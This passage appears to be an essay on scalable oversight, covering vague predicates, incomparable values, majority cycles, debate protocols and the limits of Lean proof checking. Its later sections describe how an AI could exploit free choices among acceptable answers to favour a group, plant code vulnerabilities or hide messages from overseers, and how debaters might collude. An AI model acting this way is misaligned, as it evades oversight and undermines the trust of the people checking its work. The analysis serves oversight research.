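Another participant agreed that the question isn't in NP but thought that this description obscured the real difficulty. Theorists generally believe that it is hard to verify a count of the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, but one can still compute the count slowly by trying all 2ⁿ assignments. For the fridge, the participant couldn't describe any method, however slow. If the shopper had a quick way to score each fridge, they could easily answer the question by scoring every fridge and picking the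 highest.

Classes such as P and NP sort problems that someone has already stated as computations, so they don't apply to the fridge question. The notation can make this easy to miss, because ∀q ¬Better(q, p₀) looks the same for fridges as for the workshop's lamps. But the shopper has no definition of "better" to match the workshop's formula for profit.

A certificate doesn't help either. If an AI system gives the shopper a mathematical proof that one fridge is the best, the shopper could have every step checked and still not know whether the proof's assumptions about their values are right.

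Many people buy fridges and are happy with them. One participant who sided with Christiano didn't much care about hidden flaws in a fridge, unless building a better one would be easier than noticing them. Shoppers can also compare two fridges without a formula, much as the judge in the vacation debate compared Alaska with Bali. Debate relies on this ability. It replaces "best for me" with "the one I would choose after hearing both sides", which at least gives the judge a procedure for answering. The two can differ, since people sometimes regret even careful purchases.

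### What the formal work takes for granted

According to Lechner and colleagues, the hard-to-compute function at the centre of scalable oversight encodes people's true preferences. Researchers therefore assume that every situation has a right answer, even if people can't work it out. In their own model of debate, Lechner and colleagues similarly assume that each question has exactly one answer that the Proposer can establish whatever the Responder argues. This assumption excludes questions on which good arguments could establish both answers or neither.

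Zhang and colleagues explicitly limit their model to statements that have a definite truth value. In their protocol, a question that only asks the AI system to clarify something can guide later checks, but it never counts as evidence. The organiser and the system must agree on what "conflict" means before any check can count for or against the schedule.

These assumptions are reasonable, since a theorem has to be about something definite. But to apply the guarantees to the fridge question, someone first has to turn it into a different question.

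### Vague predicates

The sorites paradox starts from the claim that one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, it seems two don't either, and so on, which leads to the conclusion that no amount of wheat makes a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the paradox to the apparent lack of a sharp boundary between heaps and non-heaps.

The same argument works for "readable code". Let R(n) mean "a function of n lines is readable", where the functions differ only in length.

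1. R(10)
2. ∀n (R(n) → R(n + 1))
3. Therefore R(10,000).

The first statement is true and the last is false. The second looks true because nobody can name a length at which adding one more line makes a readable function unreadable.

Reviewers can make this mistake without having heard of the paradox. If an AI system adds lines to a function one at a time, and a reviewer checks only whether each new line makes the function unreadable, the reviewer could approve 9,990 additions and end up with code that nobody can follow. Comparing each version with the original as well as with the previous one would be safer.

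"Misleading summary" is vague in a similar way. Suppose a report on a drug contains forty minor caveats. A summary that includes them all isn't misleading, and leaving out one more minor caveat never seems to make a fair summary misleading, yet a summary that leaves out all forty may be very misleading. This reasoning applies only if every caveat is minor. If one caveat is that researchers tested the drug only on mice, leaving it out is a clear flaw that a critic can point to.

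To reject the conclusion about readable code, one has to deny the second line. By the rule for negating a "for all" claim, its denial is:

∃n (R(n) ∧ ¬R(n + 1))

This formula means that readability has a sharp boundary, where some length is readable but one line more is not. A witness would be the exact number of lines at that boundary. Nobody can produce that number, and philosophers disagree about why.

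Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries but nobody can discover where they are. Perhaps 87 lines are readable and 88 are not. Ordinary logic then applies unchanged to vague words, and every statement about readability is true or false. The main objection is that it is hard to believe people's loose use of "readable" could pick out 87 instead of 88.

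Kit Fine developed the main rival, supervaluationism, in the 1970s. On this view, there are many acceptable ways to make a vague word precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the cut-off for a "readable" function can acceptably be set anywhere from 60 to 120 lines. "A 50-line function is readable" is true, the same claim about a 200-line function is false, and the claim about a 90-line function is neither.

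On Fine's view, "there is a sharp boundary" is true, because every acceptable cut-off creates one. But no particular number is the boundary on all of them. If Last(n, c) means "n is the last readable length when the cut-off is c", then:

- ∀c ∃n Last(n, c) is true
- ∃n ∀c Last(n, c) is false

The festival had the same pattern, with a plan for every contingency but no plan that handled them all.

A "there exists" claim can therefore be true even though it has no witness. Williamson holds that there is a witness but it is hidden, while Fine holds that there isn't one. On Fine's view, the second line of the argument is also false, but no number is a counterexample. More time or skill may help a critic find the input that triggers a backdoor, but neither would produce this counterexample. The claim also no longer fits Hintikka's game, because someone defending the sharp boundary would have to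 name a number, and on Fine's view no number is right.

Fine's critics find it odd that a "there exists" claim could be true with no true instance. They also point out that "acceptable cut-off" is itself vague. If 60 lines is an acceptable cut-off, 59 probably is too, and the paradox starts again.

A judge doesn't have to settle this dispute. On both views, nobody can know that the 90-line function is readable, so an AI system that is certain about it is overconfident. The choice of theory matters more for measuring how accurate a system or a judge is. When two careful reviewers disagree about the 90-line function, Williamson has to say that one of them is wrong, but Fine doesn't. A test that labels every summary either "misleading" or "not misleading" may count some answers as mistakes even though there was no right answer. It would be better to give borderline cases their own label.

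### Domains that nobody can list

A domain can be infinite without being open. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but a simple rule generates all of them by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1. This is why the proof that Euclid's method always stops could cover infinitely many pairs of numbers. Nobody has such a rule for "all the risks of opening a new well". The town's health officer might list contamination, collapse and drought and show that each is under control, but that wouldn't rule out a fourth kind of risk.

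| Domain | Size | Does a known rule generate every member? | What could establish a "for all" claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit inputs | About 18 quintillion | Yes | A proof or a very long search |
| Whole numbers | Infinite | Yes | A proof |
| Risks of a new well | Unknown, perhaps small | No | Nothing, until someone fixes what counts as a risk |

Perhaps only nine things can go wrong with the well. Even with a domain that small, the officer couldn't know that her list was complete.

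Defining the domain of objections as every English text of up to 1,000 words makes it finite, but this moves the difficulty into the predicate, because someone must still decide which texts are sound objections. An officer who didn't know that arsenic can get into well water might pass over "Nobody tested for arsenic", even though it is in the domain.

Debate has a closed domain. In the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), y ranges only over statements that a debater could make, and H is the judge's verdict on them. "All objections" then means all objections that someone can put into words and this judge can recognise. An objection has no effect on the verdict if it depends on an idea that the judge can't grasp even with a debater's help.

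People sometimes discover kinds of things that an earlier claim didn't cover. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a program takes can reveal its secret key. If someone had proved a few years earlier that a program's output never depended on the key, the theorem would have been correct. But "output" probably wouldn't have included the running time, so the program might still have leaked the key.

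### Is this change to payment software safe to merge?

An online shop's software asks a bank to charge a customer's card and gives up if the bank doesn't reply within ten seconds. An AI system has written a change that makes the software try again. An engineer has to decide whether the change is safe to merge into the shop's program.

"Safe" covers several requirements. In the table, s is a possible sequence of events (requests, replies and delays), o is an order, f is a function in the new code and r is a risk.

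| Part of "safe" | Written out | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The bank never charges an order twice | ∀s ∀o Charges(s, o) ≤ 1 | Assumptions about the bank |
| Payments that get a prompt reply work as before | ∀s (Prompt(s) → New(s) = Old(s)) | Nothing |
| Customers don't wait too long | ∀s Wait(s) ≤ T | A value for T |
| Other engineers can follow the code | ∀f Lines(f) ≤ L | A value for L, or a better test |
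| Nothing else goes badly wrong | ∀r ¬Serious(r) | A rule for what r can be |

"The software never charges a card twice for the same purchase" is a universal claim that a judge can start checking at once. Suppose the bank charges the card but takes eleven seconds to reply, and by then the software has given up and sent the request again. The bank charges the card a second time, which is a counterexample the engineer can follow in a minute. The usual remedy is to put the same reference number on both requests so that the bank ignores the second. A proof that this works has to assume that the bank remembers the number. If the bank deletes its reference numbers after a day and the software retries after that, the proof doesn't apply.

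The requirement about prompt replies is also ready to check, because "prompt" is defined as within ten seconds and the judge can compare the old program with the new one on those sequences.

When a question asks whether a customer waits "too long", someone has to choose a threshold T, because the term is vague. Setting T at 30 seconds makes the claim precise and limits the change to two ten-second attempts, since three would use up the whole allowance before the software had done anything else. But the exact cutoff is arbitrary. A wait of 31 seconds refutes the formula without doing the customer any real harm, so a judge should not treat that counterexample as seriously as a double charge.

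Readability is harder to replace with a number. A limit of 60 lines per function is easy to check, but a 60-line function can still be baffling. The engineer could instead ask two colleagues to explain, within fifteen minutes, what the software does when the bank fails to reply. This is closer to what people mean by "readable", but it tests only two people and is not a universal claim, since two other colleagues might have failed.

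**Everything else.** Thieves could use the automatic retries to test stolen card numbers faster. A bank that is recovering from a breakdown could receive a flood of repeated requests and break down again. Once someone has thought of these risks, each can become a requirement, such as "at most three attempts per card per hour". The last row of the table still says "nothing else", however many requirements the engineer adds. (Whether the remaining risk is worth taking for the sake of fewer lost sales is a question about values.)

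Most of this list is easy to check. But in the discussion below his post, Wentworth argues that a single property is enough to cause trouble if safety depends on it and nobody can verify it. His argument is strong for the AI systems he has in mind, which could kill people, but weaker for a shop, which can usually refund a customer and undo the change.

### What the repairs cost

The payment example had two fixes, a more precise definition and a narrower domain. A third is to drop the claim about the world and report only what a search found.

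Defining a vague term more precisely slightly changes the question. The difference grows when an AI system works towards the definition. For example, a system that has to keep functions under 60 lines can split one baffling 200-line function into four baffling 50-line ones. Definitions that work in familiar cases can also fail in new ones. Wentworth's list of properties that are vital and hard to verify includes whether an AI system's notions of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations as people's do.

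Precise definitions also take work. A participant in the same discussion imagined paying a contractor for a large piece of C code. Stating formally what the code should do could take at least as much effort as writing it, even if the customer knows what to ask for. AI systems can now draft such statements, but the customer then has to check them.

Fine's theory suggests a more cautious way to sharpen a word than picking one cut-off. The judge can accept only what passes on every acceptable cut-off and reject only what fails on every one. With the limits used earlier, functions of up to 60 lines pass, those over 120 fail, and a person reviews the rest. This avoids arbitrary verdicts near a single cut-off, but it leaves the hardest cases undecided, and the judge still has to choose the two limits.

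Limiting the domain means the claim no longer covers anything outside it. "The software resists every attack on this list" may be provable, but an attacker can also read the list and try something else. People also tend to drop the limit when they repeat the claim, so a manager may hear only that the software is "secure".

"No flaw was found by this search" is the easiest claim to establish, because it describes a past event that good records can confirm. To use it as evidence that there is no flaw, the judge needs to know how likely the search was to find one if there was one. For the conference schedule, Zhang and colleagues could calculate this likelihood from the number of requirements, but nobody knows how many risks the payment change has. Tests with hidden flaws don't provide the likelihood either, because researchers can hide only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and a critic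 that finds 95% of those might find none of the others.

### What a proof checker can't confirm

Sharp definitions work best in mathematics, and by 2026 AI systems were writing proofs that no person could read in full. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and announced a day later that it had "full confidence" in the proof. The part of Lean that checks proofs is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

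The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀a ∀b ∀c ∀n (n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ)

This statement is false, though it looks right. Its variables range over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it.

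A mistake that makes a statement false is fairly safe, because every attempt to prove it will fail, but a mistake that leaves the statement true is more dangerous. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a system that has to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true and provable, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong one.

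The subtlest example has a hidden "there exists". Suppose a text defines m as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets m to 0, and Lean then accepts simple facts about m, although the original text didn't define any number.

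Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program, even one that could solve the halting problem, can always tell whether a number fitting this kind of definition exists. They allow any polynomial equation with at least nine unknowns in place of x + y = n, and ask whether there exists an n such that, for all values of the unknowns, the equation fails. This existential-universal claim over an infinite domain is precise but impossible to decide in general, though they describe the difficulty as one of resolving ambiguity. A cautious translator could require a proof that the number exists before translating. It would reject some good definitions but never accept one that no number satisfies.

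Translation errors are common enough to matter. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries.

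Meta had a worse result in spring 2026, when it announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Its paper reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through them and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Bastounis and colleagues note that Meta relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

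Sometimes the formal statement is right, but the checker verified something different from the accompanying explanation. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a true statement about a polynomial with a faulty proof, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. They also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the accompanying Lean code. One bound in the paper needs four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the code needs five and is therefore weaker.

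This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI has suggested its models may have found two different proofs. Readers can rely on the code to tell whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to use the paper's bound in other work can't assume that Lean has checked it.

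How much a person must read depends on the length of the statement, not the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem fits on one line. Other statements depend on long definitions. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, that takes more than 10,000 lines of code. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of it, but Xena reports not having met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups.

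Xena suggests that the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some errors. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would have been false and the proof would have failed. But if the list had accidentally included too much, the theorem would only have become easier to prove.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call automated proof a dead end and name specification as one of its three fatal weaknesses. This is too pessimistic for a theorem that fits on one line, since a mathematician can read the statement and let the checker verify the proof. Their worry is more convincing when the definitions run to thousands of lines, or when the claim is about software.

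de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean and proved it correct "for every possible input". What "correct" means for such a program is less obvious than it sounds. One natural requirement is that compressing any file and then decompressing it returns the original:

∀x Decompress(Compress(x)) = x

A program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies the requirement that every original file be recoverable, but it compresses nothing. Adding "and the compressed file is always smaller" makes the requirement impossible to meet, because there are fewer short files than long ones, and two files that compress to the same result can't both be recovered. Someone has to settle for "usually much smaller on typical files", and then decide how much smaller, how often, and which files are typical.

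## What happens when the question turns on values?

A precise question with a short list of options can still lack a best answer. For example, someone has to decide how far a donated liver may travel. Offering it to the whole country gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but a longer journey costs more and puts the organ at risk. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a study that simulated hundreds of allocation policies using US transplant records. For each policy, the researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances and how sick the recipients were. To call one of these policies the best, an AI system has to decide how many deaths a gain in regional fairness is worth, which no simulation can determine.

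### Optimal and maximal

Suppose that a national policy N is fairer between regions, a local policy L leads to fewer deaths, and the two are incomparable, so that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. Whether N is "the best" then depends on a distinction that Sen (1997) draws in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*:

- p is optimal if it is at least as good as every option: ∀q AtLeastAsGood(p, q)
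- p is maximal if no option is better: ∀q ¬Better(q, p)

An optimal option is always maximal. The reverse holds if every pair can be compared, because an option that is not better than p must then be worse or equally good. But if N and L are the only policies, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

A critic can refute the claim that N is optimal by showing that L is incomparable with N. To refute the claim that N is maximal, the critic has to find a policy better than N.

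Sen points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. A liver won't stay usable while a committee tries to rank policies N and L. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the committee has no justified choice under a theory that justifies only optimal choices, but can choose either policy under one that requires only maximality.

### Are the options really incomparable?

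The usual evidence is the small-improvement argument. Chang's *Hard Choices* applies it to a diner who is choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet and cares only about taste:

1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream is better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with whipped cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. If the pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet.
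5. So the pie and the sorbet are not equally good.

Chang chose taste to counter the objection that one dessert is better and the diner can't tell which. That objection is implausible here because the diner has tried both and is the authority on what tastes good to them. It is stronger for the liver policies, where a committee may well have overlooked something.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that such options can still be comparable, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so she works back up the series and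 concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

Chang's argument looks very much like the one about adding one line at a time to readable code. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that if "comparable" is vague, Chang's argument is probably a sorites, and if the term is precise, the argument either assumes its conclusion or will convince nobody who doubts that conclusion.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome argues that there is no fourth relation beyond better, worse and equally good, and that "better" is simply vague. His example is a student of Sartre's who had to choose between caring for his mother and leaving occupied France to join the Free French. Staying is better if the journey is nearly hopeless, and leaving is better if the journey is easy and the student would contribute a great deal. The cases in between are borderline, just as some colours are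 neither clearly redder than a certain orange nor clearly not redder. Broome once supported this view with a general principle about comparisons, but now accepts that the principle has counterexamples. He still thinks vagueness better explains why the case for leaving seems to grow gradually stronger as the journey gets easier.

These views have different consequences for a judge who has to rule on the pie:

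| View of the pie and the sorbet | "The pie is at least as good" | "The sorbet is not better" |
|---|---|---|
| No positive relation holds | False | True |
| They are on a par | False | True |
| "Better" is vague here | Neither clearly true nor clearly false | Neither clearly true nor clearly false |
| One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Unknown | Unknown |

Claiming that the pie is maximal rather than optimal therefore helps only on the first two views. On Broome's view, we can safely say only that the sorbet isn't definitely better.

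### Arguing that there is no best answer

In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, when the question is where to go on vacation, Alice may argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. She is in effect claiming that for every advantage of Bali there exists an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't weigh against it. To defeat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali for which Alaska has no such advantage.

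They call this admitting ignorance, but Alice might know everything about both places. The judge could ask her what information would settle the question. If she is ignorant, she may be able to name some, such as how long a passport takes to arrive, but if the places are incomparable, no further fact about them will help.

Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater successfully defends it, since debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to say that nobody can know. Developers would notice if debaters said this all the time. They might not notice a debater who should have admitted ignorance and didn't, if the opponent couldn't win by pointing that out.

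### When a majority goes round in a circle

Judges can also fail to find a best plan when each of them has a complete ranking. Suppose that three judges decide by majority vote:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If "better" means "preferred by a majority", the claim "there is a plan at least as good as every other" is false. No plan is even maximal, because each one loses to another.

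In a two-step debate, whoever names a plan first therefore loses. If Alice names A, Bob answers with C; if she names B, he answers with A; and if she names C, he answers with B. His win is not evidence that Alice was dishonest or chose badly, and a training process that rewarded only wins would punish her whatever she answered.

A plan that a majority prefers to each of the others is called a Condorcet winner, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under its assumptions about preferences, that if three or more answers have no such winner, some of them form a cycle. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, show that these three rankings produce a cycle whenever each group holding one of them is smaller than half of the total, even if the groups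 differ in size.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Standard training on human preferences can hide this cycle, because it gives each answer a single score, and scores always put the answers in a consistent order. A gets the highest score if people compare only A with B and B with C, but B does if they compare only B with C and C with A. The highest-scoring answer therefore depends on which comparisons someone chose to collect.

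One option is to let Alice name a lottery over the plans. If she gives each plan a one-third chance, no plan Bob names will beat her lottery on average. So there exists a lottery that does at least as well as every plan, although no single plan does. But the judges still have to carry out whichever plan the lottery picks, and two of the three would prefer another. Pásztor and colleagues add that randomness is undesirable where people need consistency.

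Their own proposal is a game in which a Leader answers first, then a Follower sees that answer and tries to improve on it. The Leader learns to pick the answer that loses by the smallest margin. Suppose the three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, in the order of the table. Plan A loses to C by 60 to 40, B loses to A by 65 to 35, and C loses to B by 75 to 25, so the Leader picks A. This rule is reasonable, but it doesn't make A the best plan, since 60% of people still prefer C.

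### What makes a verdict about values right?

Chang says that the diner has "first-personal authority" over which dessert tastes better, meaning that the diner's judgement, within a margin of error, settles the matter. A committee's judgement about livers might not have this authority. The formula Better(q, p) can therefore mean either of two things:

- the judge would prefer q to p after careful consideration, or
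- q is better than p, whatever the judge thinks.

On the first reading, the considered verdict defines the right answer. A judge who is tired, rushed or unaware of the passport can still make mistakes, but a fully considered verdict can't be wrong. On the second reading, the verdict only tracks the right answer and can be wrong even after the most careful thought. Suppose a committee hears every argument and concludes that patients in poor regions matter less. The policy it prefers is the best one by definition on the first reading, but on the second the committee has made a terrible mistake, which more debate in front of the same people may never reveal.

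If verdicts define the answer, two judges who disagree after careful thought may both be right, because "better" means something different for each of them. If verdicts are meant to identify a shared answer, at least one judge is wrong, unless the options are incomparable or the question is vague. Similarly, a majority cycle may accurately record what three people want. But if the votes are meant to identify which plan is really better, some of them must be wrong, assuming that "better than" can't form a cycle.

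Most researchers who write about oversight don't say which reading they intend. Irving and colleagues ask whether debate could lead people to give up "initially wrong moral sentiments". That phrase makes sense on both readings, since a first reaction can differ from a considered view. They suggest choosing a subject on which people are often biased when they answer alone, and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias. To score the results, someone would have to decide what the unbiased answer is.

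### Judges who are wrong in the same way

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by its logic. Irving and colleagues worry that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They suggest better instructions, training for judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and taking a majority vote.

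A vote helps if the judges make independent mistakes. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 78% of the time. If they share a bias and go wrong on the same questions, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time. A vote can also produce a cycle, which a single judge with a consistent ranking can't.

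Some encouraging results on oversight may depend on human evaluators knowing things the models don't. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work and found that this was probably part of why simple methods had succeeded. The evaluators' advantage will shrink as models improve.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a debate that works even if people are systematically wrong about some questions. He assumes that their answers are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Bob may then choose a set of questions that makes up no more than this share. Whenever the debate consults a person about one of them, Bob can replace the answer with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when:

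∃a ∀E Survives(a, E)

Here a is an argument and E is any set of errors of the permitted size, so Alice needs one argument that survives every such set.

The share of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but a debate may lead to very strange questions, all of which could fall within that 1%. One could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask, which anyone can observe, but this would still assume that people answer most of those correctly.

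Wei Dai, another alignment researcher, asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no known right answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers. This works well if the right answer is defined as the verdict people would reach after careful thought, because a larger team comes closer to that verdict. If verdicts are only evidence of the right answer, the larger team may repeat the original mistake. Irving also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it slightly. As he acknowledges, this bases ε on what is competitive rather than what is safe.

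Dai also pointed out that the judgements relevant to one question may be a tiny fraction of all possible judgements. If Bob knows the question when he chooses his set, he could overrule every judgement that matters to it, which would defeat most arguments about values. Irving replied only about the choice of ε.

The errors may also get worse under training. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that when AI agents doing alignment research are trained to satisfy reviewers, the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They are especially worried about "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Calling that judgement flawed presupposes that there is something for it to get wrong.

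### When many answers are acceptable

Suppose fifty liver policies are maximal. The claim that an acceptable policy exists is then easy to prove, and the AI system chooses the witness. The judge checks the chosen policy and rightly accepts it. But if the system makes a hundred such choices, it could favour the same group of hospitals every time without ever proposing an unacceptable policy.

In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem. Their examples include correct code that makes a later attack easier, and sound research advice that omits what the researchers have overlooked. A system could also use its choices to hide messages. Choosing one of 1,024 equally good answers conveys 10 bits, so a hundred such choices convey 1,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph.

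The natural remedy is to make the system choose at random, but the features that matter are hard to randomise. A reward for variety can lead a system to vary the names in its code while planting the same weakness each time. Another method is to accept only answers whose hash, a scrambled number computed from the answer, starts with a set number of zeros. If there are thousands of free choices, this method requires so many zeros that nobody could find a suitable answer in a reasonable time.

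Pfau and Irving propose a zero-sum game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If Bob's test doesn't label it evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't evil by his test.

Since Alice doesn't know the test, her best strategy is to spread her choices. With unlimited computing power, she ends up choosing uniformly among all the high-scoring answers. Pfau and Irving also assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score, and conclude that at least half of Alice's answers will be good.

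This conclusion doesn't follow from the assumption as stated. For example, the options could be one clean program and 99 copies of it, each with a different hidden flaw. Every bad program has the same good one nearby, but a program chosen uniformly at random is bad 99% of the time. The argument requires a separate good answer for each bad one.

Even a guarantee of one half would be far too weak for decisions where a single bad answer is a disaster. A commenter on the proposal also objected that Bob could label harmless answers "evil", so that an Alice who was always harmless would lose and learn to do harm about half the time. A defender of the game replied that Bob would mostly choose tests unrelated to safety if Alice was already harmless, and that the main aim is to stop her pursuing the same hidden goal across many answers. The defender conceded that the game probably wouldn't prevent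 every backdoor in code. Alice and Bob might also cooperate if they shared a harmful aim.

The commenter preferred to penalise a system for departing from what a careful person would do next. This directly discourages strange choices, but it requires a steady supply of human work and may limit the system to human ability. Nobody has yet reported whether the game works in practice. Pfau and Irving suggest training a model to write code with vulnerabilities, having it play the game, and then checking whether the vulnerabilities return to their normal rate.

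### Partial repairs

The simplest repair is to claim that a policy is maximal, meaning that no other policy is better, rather than optimal. A committee that has to act can defend this claim, and a single better policy still refutes it. But in a majority cycle no policy is maximal, because each one loses to another. And where many policies are maximal, the claim gives the system more freedom to choose among them for its own ends.

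A series of revisions can also make a plan worse, even if no single revision does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who leaves a career in music for one in law, then leaves law for a slightly worse career in music. Each new career may be incomparable with the one before, so each change seems permissible, but the person ends up worse off than at the start. A judge who accepts any revision that is "not worse than the current plan" can make the same mistake, and should compare each revision with all the earlier plans.

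Another fix is to name whose values the claim refers to. "Best by this committee's considered judgement" is much more definite than "best", and someone who disagrees with the committee can at least see why. Naming a committee doesn't justify choosing it, though, and a group may have no consistent ranking to report.

Even one person's values are easy to misread. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual data on human preferences because people must pick one option and can't answer "incomparable". Suppose the diner, forced to choose, picks the pie over the sorbet one day and the sorbet over the pie with cream the next. Since the diner also prefers the pie with cream to the plain pie, the data show a cycle, which makes a reasonable person look irrational. Allowing "incomparable" as an answer would prevent this, but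 people could also use it to avoid difficult questions.

A system can instead set out the trade-offs and leave the choice to people. In the liver study, the researchers identified the policies on the Pareto frontier, which are those for which no other policy did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. They left the choice among these policies to the people responsible. The claim that a policy is on the frontier is a "for all" claim with a precise predicate, and a judge can check a proposed counterexample by comparing a few numbers.

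This seems the best repair when there is time for it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure, so that no weights for combining them are correct. A frontier doesn't need such weights. But whoever chooses the measures can still influence the result, and people may struggle to choose among hundreds of policies. Wang points out that many decisions leave no time to ask anyone. A self-driving car has to choose a path at every moment, so engineers set the weights in advance.

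A frontier also doesn't show whether a choice is hard or easy. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in one respect, so both are on the frontier, but nobody should hesitate between them. The frontier doesn't show whether two options are incomparable or equally good, either.

One could still ask a system to be honest when a question may have no correct answer. According to AISI, the theorems about prover-estimator debate guarantee nothing for problems without a perfect answer, so the debate could produce anything. AISI therefore proposes looking for a weaker guarantee that the system gives its genuine best guess. Such a guarantee could apply to many more questions and would at least rule out deliberate deception. But an honest system can still be biased, and its best guess doesn't settle whose values should count.

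AISI's first attempt at a definition is roughly that no simple procedure available to the system could tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. This suits questions whose answers are too hard to find, but not yet questions that have no correct answer, because it refers to correct answers. For the liver policies, an honest system could report the expected deaths and distances, say which policy it would choose, and admit that another choice would be reasonable. The committee could check these figures against the simulation, but it would need another way to find out whether the stated preference was sincere.
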